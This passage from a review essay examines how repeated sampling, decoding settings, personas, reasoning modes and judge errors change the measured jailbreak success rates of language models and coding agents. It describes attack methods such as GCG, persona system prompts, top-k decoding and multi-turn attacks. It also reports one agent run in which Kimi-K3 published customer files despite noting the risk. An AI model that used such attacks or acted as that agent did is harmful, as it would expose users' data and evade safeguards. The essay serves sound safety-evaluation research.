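| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with five of 313 requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with about 230 of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the number rose from one to 56.

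The greedy test got the broad order right, since Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4 look safest in both columns. It could not separate Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, and which of these two looks safer depends on the number of samples. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen when there were few samples, but to more requests beyond about 1,000 samples.

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of attempts, so temperature could explain some of the gap. Its effect is probably small, because Beyer and colleagues found no significant difference between greedy answers and single random samples in their own experiments. Errors by the judge are a bigger worry. One false flag in 10,000 responses is enough to move a request into the right-hand column, so the true figures there are likely to be somewhat lower. A score of 0.75 also doesn't always mean serious help. One response with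 that score first warns that fake passports are illegal, then lists general steps for making one.

### Estimating rare harm from an unsafe copy

Few testers can collect 10,000 answers to every request. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, an old statistical method for estimating how often rare events happen. They sample from an altered copy of the model that often gives harmful answers, then correct for how much likelier the copy was than the original to give each one.

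Suppose a model gives harmful answer A to some request with probability 0.00015, and harmful answer B with probability 0.00005. The true harm rate is then 0.0002, or one in 5,000, and ten ordinary samples would almost certainly show nothing. An unsafe copy of the model gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2, and otherwise says something harmless. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw ten answers from the copy. Say three are A, two are B and five are harmless.
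2. Have the judge mark the harmful ones. The harmless ones count as zero.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For A this is 0.00015 / 0.3 = 0.0005, and for B it is 0.00005 / 0.2 = 0.00025.
4. Add the weights and divide by ten: (3 × 0.0005 + 2 × 0.00025) / 10 = 0.0002.

A different draw changes the estimate only a little. Four As and one B would give 0.000225. In general, with $k$ answers $x_i$ drawn from the copy $q$, the original model $p$, and a judge $h$ that returns 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

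$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

This is correct on average for any copy that can produce everything the original can, but a single estimate may be far off if the copy misbehaves in different ways from the original. Suppose the original also gives a third harmful answer, C, with probability 0.0001, so that the true rate is 0.0003, but the copy gives C with a probability of only 0.001. About 99 times in 100, a sample of ten answers contains no C and the estimate is about 0.0002, a third too low. About once in 100 times, the sample includes C and the estimate jumps to about 0.01, more than 30 times the true rate. A tester who does this once will therefore usually get the low figure, which makes the model look safer than it is.

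So the copy has to stay close to the original model. Angell and colleagues make it by weakening the internal signal that accompanies refusals by an adjustable amount. They then blend the copy's word choices with the original's, and have the original write the rest of the answer after the first part. To set the strength of these three adjustments, they test combinations on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that comes closest to the ideal sampler, which would produce only harmful answers, with the same relative frequencies as in the original model.

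With 1,000 samples per request, most of the estimates match or come close to the brute-force figures from 10,000 samples. Across all the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two faults that don't require a harmful request, but it was tested on only 20 leading questions for each.

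The comparison leaves out requests for which brute-force sampling produced no harmful answers, and such sampling is imprecise for rare harms. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. So nobody has directly checked the estimates for probabilities well below one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about one time in eight million with the original wording and 28% of the time with the worst rewording. The first estimate falls in the unchecked range and could be off by more than a factor of ten, but ordinary sampling also showed a large gap between wordings. In a test of 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B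 gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A tester could therefore ask one question 10,000 times, see few or no harmful answers, and miss a failure that a small change of wording would reveal within a few tries.

A tester who has a harm probability for each query can also forecast the highest harm probability in a larger set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries whose harm probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The random split made this test easier, because it put rewordings of nearly every request into both parts. The formula also assigns zero probability to any query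 worse than the worst one tested, whereas the line fitted by Jones and colleagues can extrapolate to such queries. Angell and colleagues improve on that work by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any answer that the judge would call harmful, instead of the probability of one fixed sentence.

Making the copy requires the model's weights, so developers can use this method on their own models, but outside testers can use it only on open-weight models.

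### How often one answer misleads

Most testers will continue to collect only one or a few answers per request, so it matters how often a single answer is misleading. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. (A seed is the number that starts the random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new sample.) Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen says a request "flips" if its label changes at least once.

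| Model | Requests that flip at temperature 0 | At temperature 1.0 | Over all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, so the first column ought to be zero. Hardware is part of the explanation. Graphics processors that handle many requests together can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a tiny difference may change which token the model picks. Llama gave five identical answers for 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The judge, Haiku, also added noise. It gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical, so at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone.

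Many flips are also mild, going only between refusal and partial compliance. On average, 24.9% of requests flip over the 20 answers, but only 11.4% do if partial compliance counts as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89% of them, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Answers seem to vary most where it is least clear that complying does any harm.

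Actual compliance was nonetheless mostly intermittent. Larsen counted 454 pairs of a request and a model, out of 3,504, in which the model fully complied at least once. Going by the 11.4% figure, in about 400 of these it also failed to comply at least once. For the median such pair, the expected number of tries until the first compliance is two. With 20 answers per request, the experiment would usually miss anything that happens less than once in 20 tries, so it provides little evidence about the rare failures that Angell and colleagues were looking for.

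For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single answer agrees with the majority of all 20. The two agree for 92.5% of requests, so a single answer misclassifies about 7.5%. At a fixed temperature, a single answer's agreement with the majority of five falls from 98.7% under greedy decoding to 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The high greedy figure shows that one greedy answer predicts other greedy answers well, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves for users who get a higher temperature.

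Larsen calls the majority label the ground truth, which is a questionable choice for safety. If a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time, the majority label is "refuse", and each compliance counts as a mistake by the test. A test that takes one sample flags the request as unsafe 30% of the time. Taking three samples and using the majority vote lowers this to 22%, because at least two of the three answers must be harmful. Flagging the request if any of the three answers is harmful raises it to 66%. Larsen sensibly recommends at least three samples per request, but a tester who combines them by majority vote can make the model look safer than a single sample would.

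### Why the curve seems to level off

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) uses the stricter rule, which counts a jailbreak as successful if any answer is harmful. Luo and Gowda drew one to five answers per prompt from four small models, including DistilGPT-2 and a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Success rates rose with the number of answers, most steeply at the start, and they conclude that about three answers per prompt capture most of the vulnerability a tester could observe in practice.

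The rise is real, but diminishing returns don't show that the search is nearly complete. After $N$ attempts, the expected gain from one more is the average of $p(1-p)^N$ over the requests, where $p$ is each request's chance of success per attempt, and this shrinks as $N$ grows whatever the values of $p$. In the earlier example of 100 requests, ten of them vulnerable, the expected success rate rises from 1.1% at one attempt to 2.0% at three and 2.3% at five. It seems to be flattening out, yet it reaches 7.1% at 100 attempts. We can't learn much from five answers per prompt about failures that happen once in a thousand tries. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the number of broken requests kept rising up to thousands of samples.

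The labels are also weak because Luo and Gowda used simple rules to decide which answers were harmful. One output they present as a clear success begins by restating the request for counterfeiting instructions, and it may do no more than repeat the request. Their analysis of the better-aligned Gemma model at three samples per prompt is based on only four successful outputs.

### Better prompts or more samples

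An attacker can improve a prompt as well as repeat it. Beyer and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between refining the prompt and sampling answers. They took five published attacks that refine a prompt step by step, ran them on 100 HarmBench requests against four open models, and sampled many answers to the prompts produced along the way. One refining step used as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 answers, depending on the attack.

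Researchers had usually used nearly all their computation to refine the attack prompt, then drawn a single greedy answer. Beyer and colleagues found that moving computation to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. The most efficient split matched the harm elicited by the standard approach with 100 to 200 samples and up to 100 times less computation. When they aimed to elicit more harm, the best number of samples rose to about 500, the most they tried.

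The table compares plain requests with GCG, the attack whose refinement helped most. The plain requests ran at temperature 1.0 and the attack at 0.7. The last two models had extra training to resist attacks.

| Model | Plain request, one-shot ASR | Plain request, ASR@1000 | GCG, one-shot ASR | GCG, ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 51% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 71% | 32% | 65% |
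| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 13% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 1% | 9% | 6% | 37% |

The ranking again depends on the number of attempts. Against GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 at one attempt and less safe at 50. The "deeply aligned" model shows the largest relative change under attack, from 6% to 37%, so a one-shot test would have greatly overstated the strength of its defence. A thousand plain requests were also more effective against Llama 3.1 than 50 samples with the refined prompt.

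Beyer and colleagues then looked at why sampling does so well. The answers fell roughly into refusals, compliant but useless answers, and harmful answers. Refining the prompt made refusals less common but hardly changed the share of the remaining answers that were harmful. For most of the attacks, later prompts were not consistently better than the first. Some of these attacks also collect an answer at every step and count a success if any answer works. Their success rates therefore depend partly on the number of tries, so comparing two attacks that had different numbers of tries is weak evidence of which has the better prompts.

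Two people checked 400 of the responses the judge had flagged and agreed with the judge on only a little over half. Correcting for this lowers Llama 3.1's ASR@50 under GCG from 65% to 62%, and its one-shot ASR from 32% to 25%. ASR@50 falls less because most broken requests had several flagged answers, although the correction assumes that the judge's errors on those answers are independent.

None of these four studies tested a frontier model. They used small, open models with no classifier between the model and the user, and took their main labels from automated judges. A classifier might change the results considerably. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. An output filter that misses one harmful answer in 100 at random would reduce that chance to 1%. A filter would help more against kinds of answer it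 reliably recognises, and not at all against kinds it always misses. The experiments are strong evidence that one-shot tests of a bare model overstate its safety, but they do not show how large the error is for a commercial product with added protections.

### Agents that get four chances

Tests of agents use much stronger models but repeat each task far fewer times, because each run takes minutes. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 212 software tasks that each contain a trap, such as a tool description with an instruction to send passwords to the tool. They tested 51 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and runs it in a loop. Each combination attempted every task four times. A program inspected files, logs and server records to check whether the harm had occurred, so the results do not depend on a model's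 judgement of a transcript.

An agent may avoid harm simply because it cannot do the work. To rule this out, each task has a harmless twin with the trap removed, and the agent attempts the twin four times as well. The published score is

$$\mathrm{ASR@4}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\max_{k=1,\dots,4} z_{ik},$$

where $z_{ik}$ is 1 if run $k$ of task $i$ caused the harm, and $E$ is the set of tasks whose twins the agent completed all four times.

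Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins and had an ASR@4 of 20.9%. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max each completed 97.2% of the twins, but their ASR@4 was 63.6% and 24.3% respectively. An ASR@4 does not determine the rate for a single run. The 20.9% could come from the same fifth of the tasks going wrong in every run, in which case the one-shot ASR is also 20.9% and the agent has fixed blind spots that developers could look for. It could also come from each of those tasks going wrong in one run out of four, in which case the one-shot ASR is 5.2% and the agent is unreliable across those tasks.

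An agent's behaviour can vary by chance between runs under identical conditions. In one pair of runs, the model Kimi-K3, running in Codex, was told to make a company's internal support files downloadable without a login. In the first, it noted in its reasoning that this would expose customer data and considered pausing, but it concluded that the harness's instruction to work autonomously left no room to ask, and it published the files. In the second, it decided that the instruction to work autonomously was no reason to set safety judgement aside, and it stopped. A single test would have recorded only one of these outcomes as the agent's behaviour.

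These rates do not describe everyday work, because Feng, Xiong and colleagues built the traps to be unavoidable and adjusted the tasks until a small model usually fell for them. They also ran Claude Code and Codex with the permission checks off. The rule about twins excludes tasks that an agent completes only some of the time, up to 48% of the benchmark for the weakest model, although the agent might still do damage in them.

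### Stable averages and unstable cases

A benchmark's overall rate may barely move between repeated runs even when many individual results change. If request $i$ produces harm with probability $p_i$, two runs give different results for it with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Some results change from safe to harmful and others from harmful to safe, so the changes largely cancel in the total.

Suppose the model had a 50% chance of refusing each of 200 of Larsen's 876 requests and always refused the rest. Two runs would then disagree on about 100 requests, more than a tenth of the list, but their refusal totals would typically differ by only about ten, or 1.1 percentage points. Someone who compared only the totals would think the test very reproducible.

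The average and the individual results can both be informative, and which matters more depends on the decision. A developer needs the average to tell whether a new model complies with harmful requests less often than the old one, or to estimate how many harmful answers a large number of ordinary users will receive. The average is more reliable for these purposes if it is stable across runs. Individual results matter to anyone facing a persistent attacker, who can keep trying and needs only one success. They also matter when a single failure is irreversible, as when an agent publishes private files, and when an engineer wants to check that a particular flaw is gone. If the model already refused a request half the time before a repair, one refusal afterwards is poor evidence that the repair worked.

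Average safety and the stability of the labels can also move in opposite directions. In Larsen's experiment, labels flipped most often at temperature 1.0, yet full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%, perhaps because some of the answers were incoherent. Qwen 3 8B refused the most requests of the four models (92.5%), while Gemma 3 12B had the most stable labels and refused only 78.5%. Stable labels don't show that a model is safe, because a model that complied with every request would also have stable labels.

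Close agreement between repeated runs also does not measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. An ASR@4 of 20.9% on about 195 eligible tasks has a 95% margin of error of roughly six percentage points, if the tasks are a random sample of the situations of interest. Running the same tasks again does not reduce that margin.

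## Experiments that change the settings

Repeating a test under the same settings shows only how much the results vary by chance. Customers will also change the system prompt, the reasoning mode or the sampling method, while testers mostly leave these at the default. The evidence so far suggests that the default is sometimes among the safest settings and sometimes among the least safe, so testing it alone is not reliably cautious. A tester who tries only the default cannot tell which case applies.

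### Top-k and top-p decoding

Most deployments discard unlikely tokens before drawing one at random. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, however improbable some of them are. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Suppose a model gives 95% of the probability to the first word of a refusal. Top-p with $p=0.9$ keeps only that word, so the model always begins to refuse. Top-k with $k=5$ keeps four other words, and one of them may begin an answer.

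In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference. They wrote a program that takes a model, a request and a decoding rule, and looks for any harmful answer above a minimum probability. It first draws ten ordinary answers. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations for up to ten minutes, using a judge's scores for unfinished answers as a guide.

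With Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings (top-p 0.9, temperature 0.6), the program found harmful answers to 24% of 128 requests. With top-k sampling, it found them for more than 90%, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20. For thirty requests, it found no harmful answer at the default settings but found one after even a slight change to them. Lin and colleagues think this suggests that safety training fits the default settings too closely, as Huang and colleagues had suggested in 2023 after testing 49 decoding configurations.

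These rates show that a harmful answer exists, not how often a user would see it. When Lin and colleagues spent the same number of tokens on ordinary sampling at the default settings, they found harmful answers to 12% of the requests instead of 24%. Their probability threshold also admits answers that may never appear in practice. An answer qualifies if it is at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical answer of the same length. They equate this with harm that appears once in 10,000 generations, but even a typical long answer is extremely unlikely to be generated word for word.

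The size of the gap between the two rules is uncertain too. At the default settings, the program ran out of time on 70% of the requests, so the 24% is a minimum, and part of the gap may exist only because top-k makes harmful answers quicker to find. Lin and colleagues also chose their judge model because it led to the most discoveries. That is a poor reason, since a judge that wrongly flags harmless text would also lead to many discoveries.

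Top-k did not break every model they tested. One model had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist disturbances to its internal signals. The program found no harmful answers at that model's default settings, and with $k=5$ it found them for only three of the 128 requests. Varying the decoding rule can therefore distinguish a model that refuses robustly from one that refuses only under its usual settings.

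### Personas in the system prompt

A system prompt unrelated to safety can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use "operational state" for the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They used three published attacks to prepare prompts against seven open models in their default state. They then sent the same prompts to each model under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait such as conscientiousness or agreeableness. The main tests used 50 AdvBench requests at temperature 0.

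Without an attack, no model complied with a harmful request in any state. With an attack, the persona could make a large difference. For Llama 2 7B, the one-shot ASR of an attack that uses the model's token probabilities rose from 2% at the default to 58% with the conscientious persona. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR of an attack that needs the model's weights fell from 54% to 2% with the agreeable persona.

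Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona was less safe than the default. That sounds damning, but it is about what we'd expect if the default were just one of six interchangeable settings. It would then be the least safe one time in six, and some persona would be worse in the other 17 or 18 combinations. Averaging their results over all 21 combinations supports this reading:

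| Setting | Average one-shot ASR |
|---|---|
| The safest of the six settings for each combination | 29.8% |
| Default | 37.8% |
| The five personas, averaged | 38.2% |
| The least safe of the six settings for each combination | 46.4% |

A default test therefore gave a fair estimate of the average over these settings but understated the worst case by nearly nine percentage points. For the one attack that needs only the model's replies, the default average was 9.7% and the worst-case average was 17.7%.

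The default system prompt gives unusual results for some models, which the averages don't show. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts, such as "Resume Editor" and "Data Analyst", from a public collection. Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 2% at the default, and every role prompt raised it, to between 10% and 86%. Llama 2 13B had an ASR of 14% at the default and between 4% and 64% with the role prompts. But for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same attack succeeded more often at the default than with any of the five personality prompts. An ASR that is already low at the default can't fall much further under other system prompts, so low default figures are the ones most worth checking.

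A persona's traits are poor predictors of its effect on ASR. The conscientious persona that raised Llama 2 7B's ASR by 56 points under one attack did not raise it under another. Rewording a persona can also change the ASR. For Llama 2 13B, the original agreeable prompt gave an ASR of 6%, while ten rewordings averaged 18.4%. Tailoring the attack prompts to each persona added little, so an attacker can benefit from a persona without knowing the system prompt in advance.

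Llama 2 7B's ASR still jumped, from 1.5% to 54%, when Park and colleagues used all 520 AdvBench requests. But on two other sets of requests, the same attack never succeeded against that model in any state. Those tests used a cruder judge that looks for refusal phrases, but this judge tends to overcount successes, so it can't easily explain the zeros. The size of the effect evidently depends on the requests.

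An attacker who can choose the persona separately for each request succeeds on more requests than the results for any single persona suggest. Of the 162 AdvBench requests for malicious software, 12% failed in all six states. The share was higher for terrorist content (67% of 12 requests) and material endangering children (60% of 10 requests), but these groups are small.

How temperature changes these effects is unclear. Park and colleagues varied it only for Llama 2 7B, and the three attacks behaved differently. For the attack that uses token probabilities, the states differed most at temperature 0 and converged as the temperature rose. For the attack that needs the weights, the states started close together and spread apart. For the third attack, ASR stayed between 0% and 18% with no clear trend. The jump from 2% to 58% was measured with the token-probability attack at temperature 0, where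 its results differ most between states. At temperature 1.0, the same attack's default ASR was already 20%, up from 2%. Beyer and colleagues found no significant difference between greedy answers and single random samples, but some attacks are evidently an exception.

### Reasoning mode

Users of many current models can turn reasoning off to save time or money. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off. In the multi-turn tests, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies during the conversation. Attack success rate (ASR) here means the share of attempts that succeeded.

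| Grok 4.1 Fast | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 34.15% | 23.98% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 88.30% | 43.47% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the multi-turn gap. Conley and Chang made an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, in roughly 97 conversations. Attacks within one conversation are not independent, but even if each conversation is counted as one trial, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, far less than the observed 45.

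Whether reasoning caused the improvement is less certain. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal. They could not inspect how xAI serves the two modes, and the modes may differ in other ways. This is the only pair of modes among their 15 models, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models safer in general. They tested without system prompts or content filters. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, which gives it an interest in alarming results.

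Reasoning did not make the model safe either. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast still had the third-highest multi-turn ASR of the 15.

Changing the test method can shift a result as much as changing the reasoning mode did. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut one attack's budget against OpenAI's GPT-5 from 50 interactions to ten, which also removed its restarts. The attack's ASR fell from 81% to 46%. Another attack on GPT-5 had an ASR of 71% when scored by its own judge and 12% when three judges had to agree. The Grok comparison is informative because Conley and Chang used the same test procedure for both modes.

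Whether a published result understates or overstates the risk depends on which mode customers use. If a developer publishes the 43% figure and most customers use the non-reasoning mode, the published risk is about half the real one. If most customers use reasoning, a test without it overstates the risk. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* calls the non-reasoning mode the default, but Cisco's report does not. In a summary of the results, Cisco asks developers to document how reasoning modes, temperature, system-prompt settings and safeguard levels affect safety. It says it knows of no public benchmark or model card that captures a difference this large.

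### Variation at temperature zero

Some variation remains even at temperature zero, because of the rounding differences that contributed to Larsen's greedy flips. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the service was.

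In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil and colleagues found that accuracy varied by 15% from run to run, while the gap between the best and worst possible results over ten runs was up to 70%. The best possible result counts a question as right if the model answered it correctly in any of the ten runs, and the worst possible result counts it only if the model did so in all ten. The gap is larger because it includes every question the model answered correctly in some runs but not others, whereas these changes can cancel out in a run's overall accuracy.

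Atil and colleagues measured accuracy, not safety. The closest safety equivalent is Larsen's 2026 experiment, in which 5% to 12% of harmful requests received different labels across five greedy answers, partly because the judge was inconsistent. His models were small and open, and a hosted frontier model may vary more or less. In either case, a single refusal at temperature zero does not prove that the model will refuse the same request later. Lin and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the easy case because each prompt then has exactly one possible output, but this is true only if the computation is repeatable.

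### Settings an attacker can reach

Whether an unsafe setting belongs in a worst-case figure depends on who can select it. Providers differ, but the usual division is roughly as follows:

| Setting | User of a chat product | Customer with programming access | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, including a persona requested in a message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning mode | Often | Usually | Yes |
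| System prompt | No | Usually | Yes |
| Temperature and top-p | Rarely | Often | Yes |
| Any other decoding rule, such as top-k | No | Depends on the provider | Yes |
| Input and output classifiers | No | Only if the provider allows it | Yes |

A worst-case figure should use the most harmful value of every setting that the attacker in the threat model can change, and keep the rest at the values used in deployment. For a chat product with a fixed top-p rule, the 90% discovery rate under top-k is irrelevant. The tester should use the product's real system prompt, since a blank one may make the model safer or less safe. If users can turn reasoning off, the figure has to include that mode. For a model with public weights, every row is relevant, and the attacker can also retrain the model, so the choice of persona may be a minor concern.

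A developer who sells access to many companies has a harder case, because each company picks its own system prompt. For accidental harm to ordinary users, it makes sense to average over the prompts that these companies are likely to write, weighted by use. But an attacker can try several public products built on the same model and stay with the one with the weakest safeguards. The attacker is then in effect choosing among the companies' system prompts, so the worst of the 15 role prompts is more relevant than their average.

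Batching belongs in neither group because nobody chooses its outcome. A tester should average over it, as with any other random step, but an attacker who repeats a request gets a new random draw each time.

Searching for the worst setting can also overstate the danger. If a tester tries 36 combinations of persona, temperature and reasoning mode on 50 requests, the highest ASR will be partly due to luck. Some combinations would probably score higher than others even if all were equally safe. The usual remedy is to pick the worst setting using one set of requests and measure its ASR on another.

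## Re-analyses of published attack success rates

Researchers use attack success rates to rank attacks and models, and readers compare rates from different papers. These comparisons can mislead when one rate is based on a single attempt and the other on hundreds, or when the judge makes more mistakes on one set of responses than on the other. Researchers who repeated or rescored published experiments found both problems. Many of the errors make models look less safe than they are, whereas a one-shot test usually makes them look safer than they are.

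### What a rate is meant to estimate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports a conclusion about the models or the attacks. They use the statistical idea of an *estimand*, the quantity a measured figure is meant to estimate. For example, if 65% of patients in a clinical trial are alive after three years, the estimand is the three-year survival rate of everyone who might receive the treatment. Comparing that figure with another treatment's two-year survival rate would be unfair, even with larger trials, because patients have less time to die in two years than in three.

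An estimand for an attack has four parts: a definition of a harmful response, a population of harmful requests, the attacker's knowledge and resources, and a rule for combining many attempts into one result per request. The test uses a judge as a proxy for the definition and a list of prompts as a proxy for the population.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two estimands are worth comparing, and *measurement validity* means that each rate accurately estimates its estimand. Comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one lacks conceptual coherence even if the data are perfect. A judge that makes more mistakes with one model than with another undermines measurement validity, even if the tester follows the same procedure for both.

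The names of the rates don't help much in checking coherence, because papers use the same name for different calculations. In a comparison of 17 attacks by Chu and colleagues, "Top-1" counts a request as broken if any of an attack's prompts works on it. The paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best prompt over all requests. If three prompts each break a different third of the requests, the first calculation gives 100% and the second gives 33%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

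### The best of 392 responses against one

Their main case is the 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues tested 49 decoding configurations. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B for their own method, which changes only the decoding settings, and 31% for GCG, which refines text added to the request.

They had calculated the two rates differently. For their own method, they sampled eight responses in each of 49 configurations, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a similar model acted as the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 refining steps and then sampled one response in one configuration.

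The 89% is therefore roughly an ASR@392, while the 31% is a one-shot ASR. If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.6% per attempt would be enough to reach 89% in 392 attempts, so the two figures can't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the prompts from its intermediate steps.

The original comparison has some merit, because attackers care about computation as well as the number of responses, and a count of responses leaves out the computation used by GCG's 500 refining steps. Changing the decoding settings may well break this model with less computation than GCG. But that would not show that any of the settings makes a single response more likely to be harmful.

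Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, using the same 100 requests and 49 configurations. They sampled 49 responses to each request in each configuration, and also tried temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For the 13B model, the one-shot attack success rate (ASR) stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature and when top-k or top-p allowed more tokens. One-shot ASR rose more clearly for the 7B model.

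ASR@49 can rise while one-shot ASR stays the same because temperature changes how the success probability is distributed over the requests. At low temperatures, many requests have a success probability of practically zero. Raising the temperature lowers the probability for many of the other requests, but lifts many of the hardest ones slightly above zero. An invented example with 100 requests shows how much difference this makes:

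| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability of 20 easy requests | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Success probability of 80 hard requests | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| One-shot ASR | 20% | 20% |
| ASR@49 | 20% | 94% |

At the low temperature, repeating a request doesn't raise the success rate, because easy requests succeed on the first attempt and hard ones never succeed. At the high temperature, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. For a given average success rate per attempt, ASR@N is lowest when each request either always succeeds or never does, and highest when all requests have the same chance of success.

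Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the increase in ASR comes from combining varied outputs with many attempts, not from the decoding settings alone. Temperature hardly matters to someone who asks the 13B model once, but raising it greatly helps an attacker who can ask 49 times. Huang and colleagues were therefore right to warn about such an attacker, although their comparison with GCG did not establish that risk.

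### Plain requests as a baseline

Chu and colleagues made a similar mismatched comparison, giving each attack about 50 attempts per request but the baseline only one attempt with the plain request. For Llama 2 7B, the baseline ASR was 31%, the best attack reached 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 plain requests at temperature 2.0, the ASR@50 was 83%. Much of the attacks' apparent advantage may therefore have come from the number of attempts.

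The 83% is probably too high as a measure of harm, partly because many of the 160 requests are not harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Several requests ask whether the model *can* do something without giving it enough detail to do it. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the plain requests succeeded on the first attempt, but these rates are less alarming given what the requests ask for.

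Unequal prompts also undermine comparisons between kinds of harm. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder. The comparison would be sound if the requests in each category were a representative sample of what users send, but researchers usually write the requests themselves.

### Errors by the judge

Even with suitable requests and the same number of attempts, the judge can distort the result. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful responses. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

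$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each but makes different kinds of mistakes. It flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses (TPR) and 16% of its harmless ones (FPR), so the reported ASR is 46%. For the second model, these rates are 90% and 30%, so the reported ASR is 60%. The second model looks less safe, though the two are equally harmful. A judge's overall accuracy therefore does not show whether its errors distort a comparison between models.

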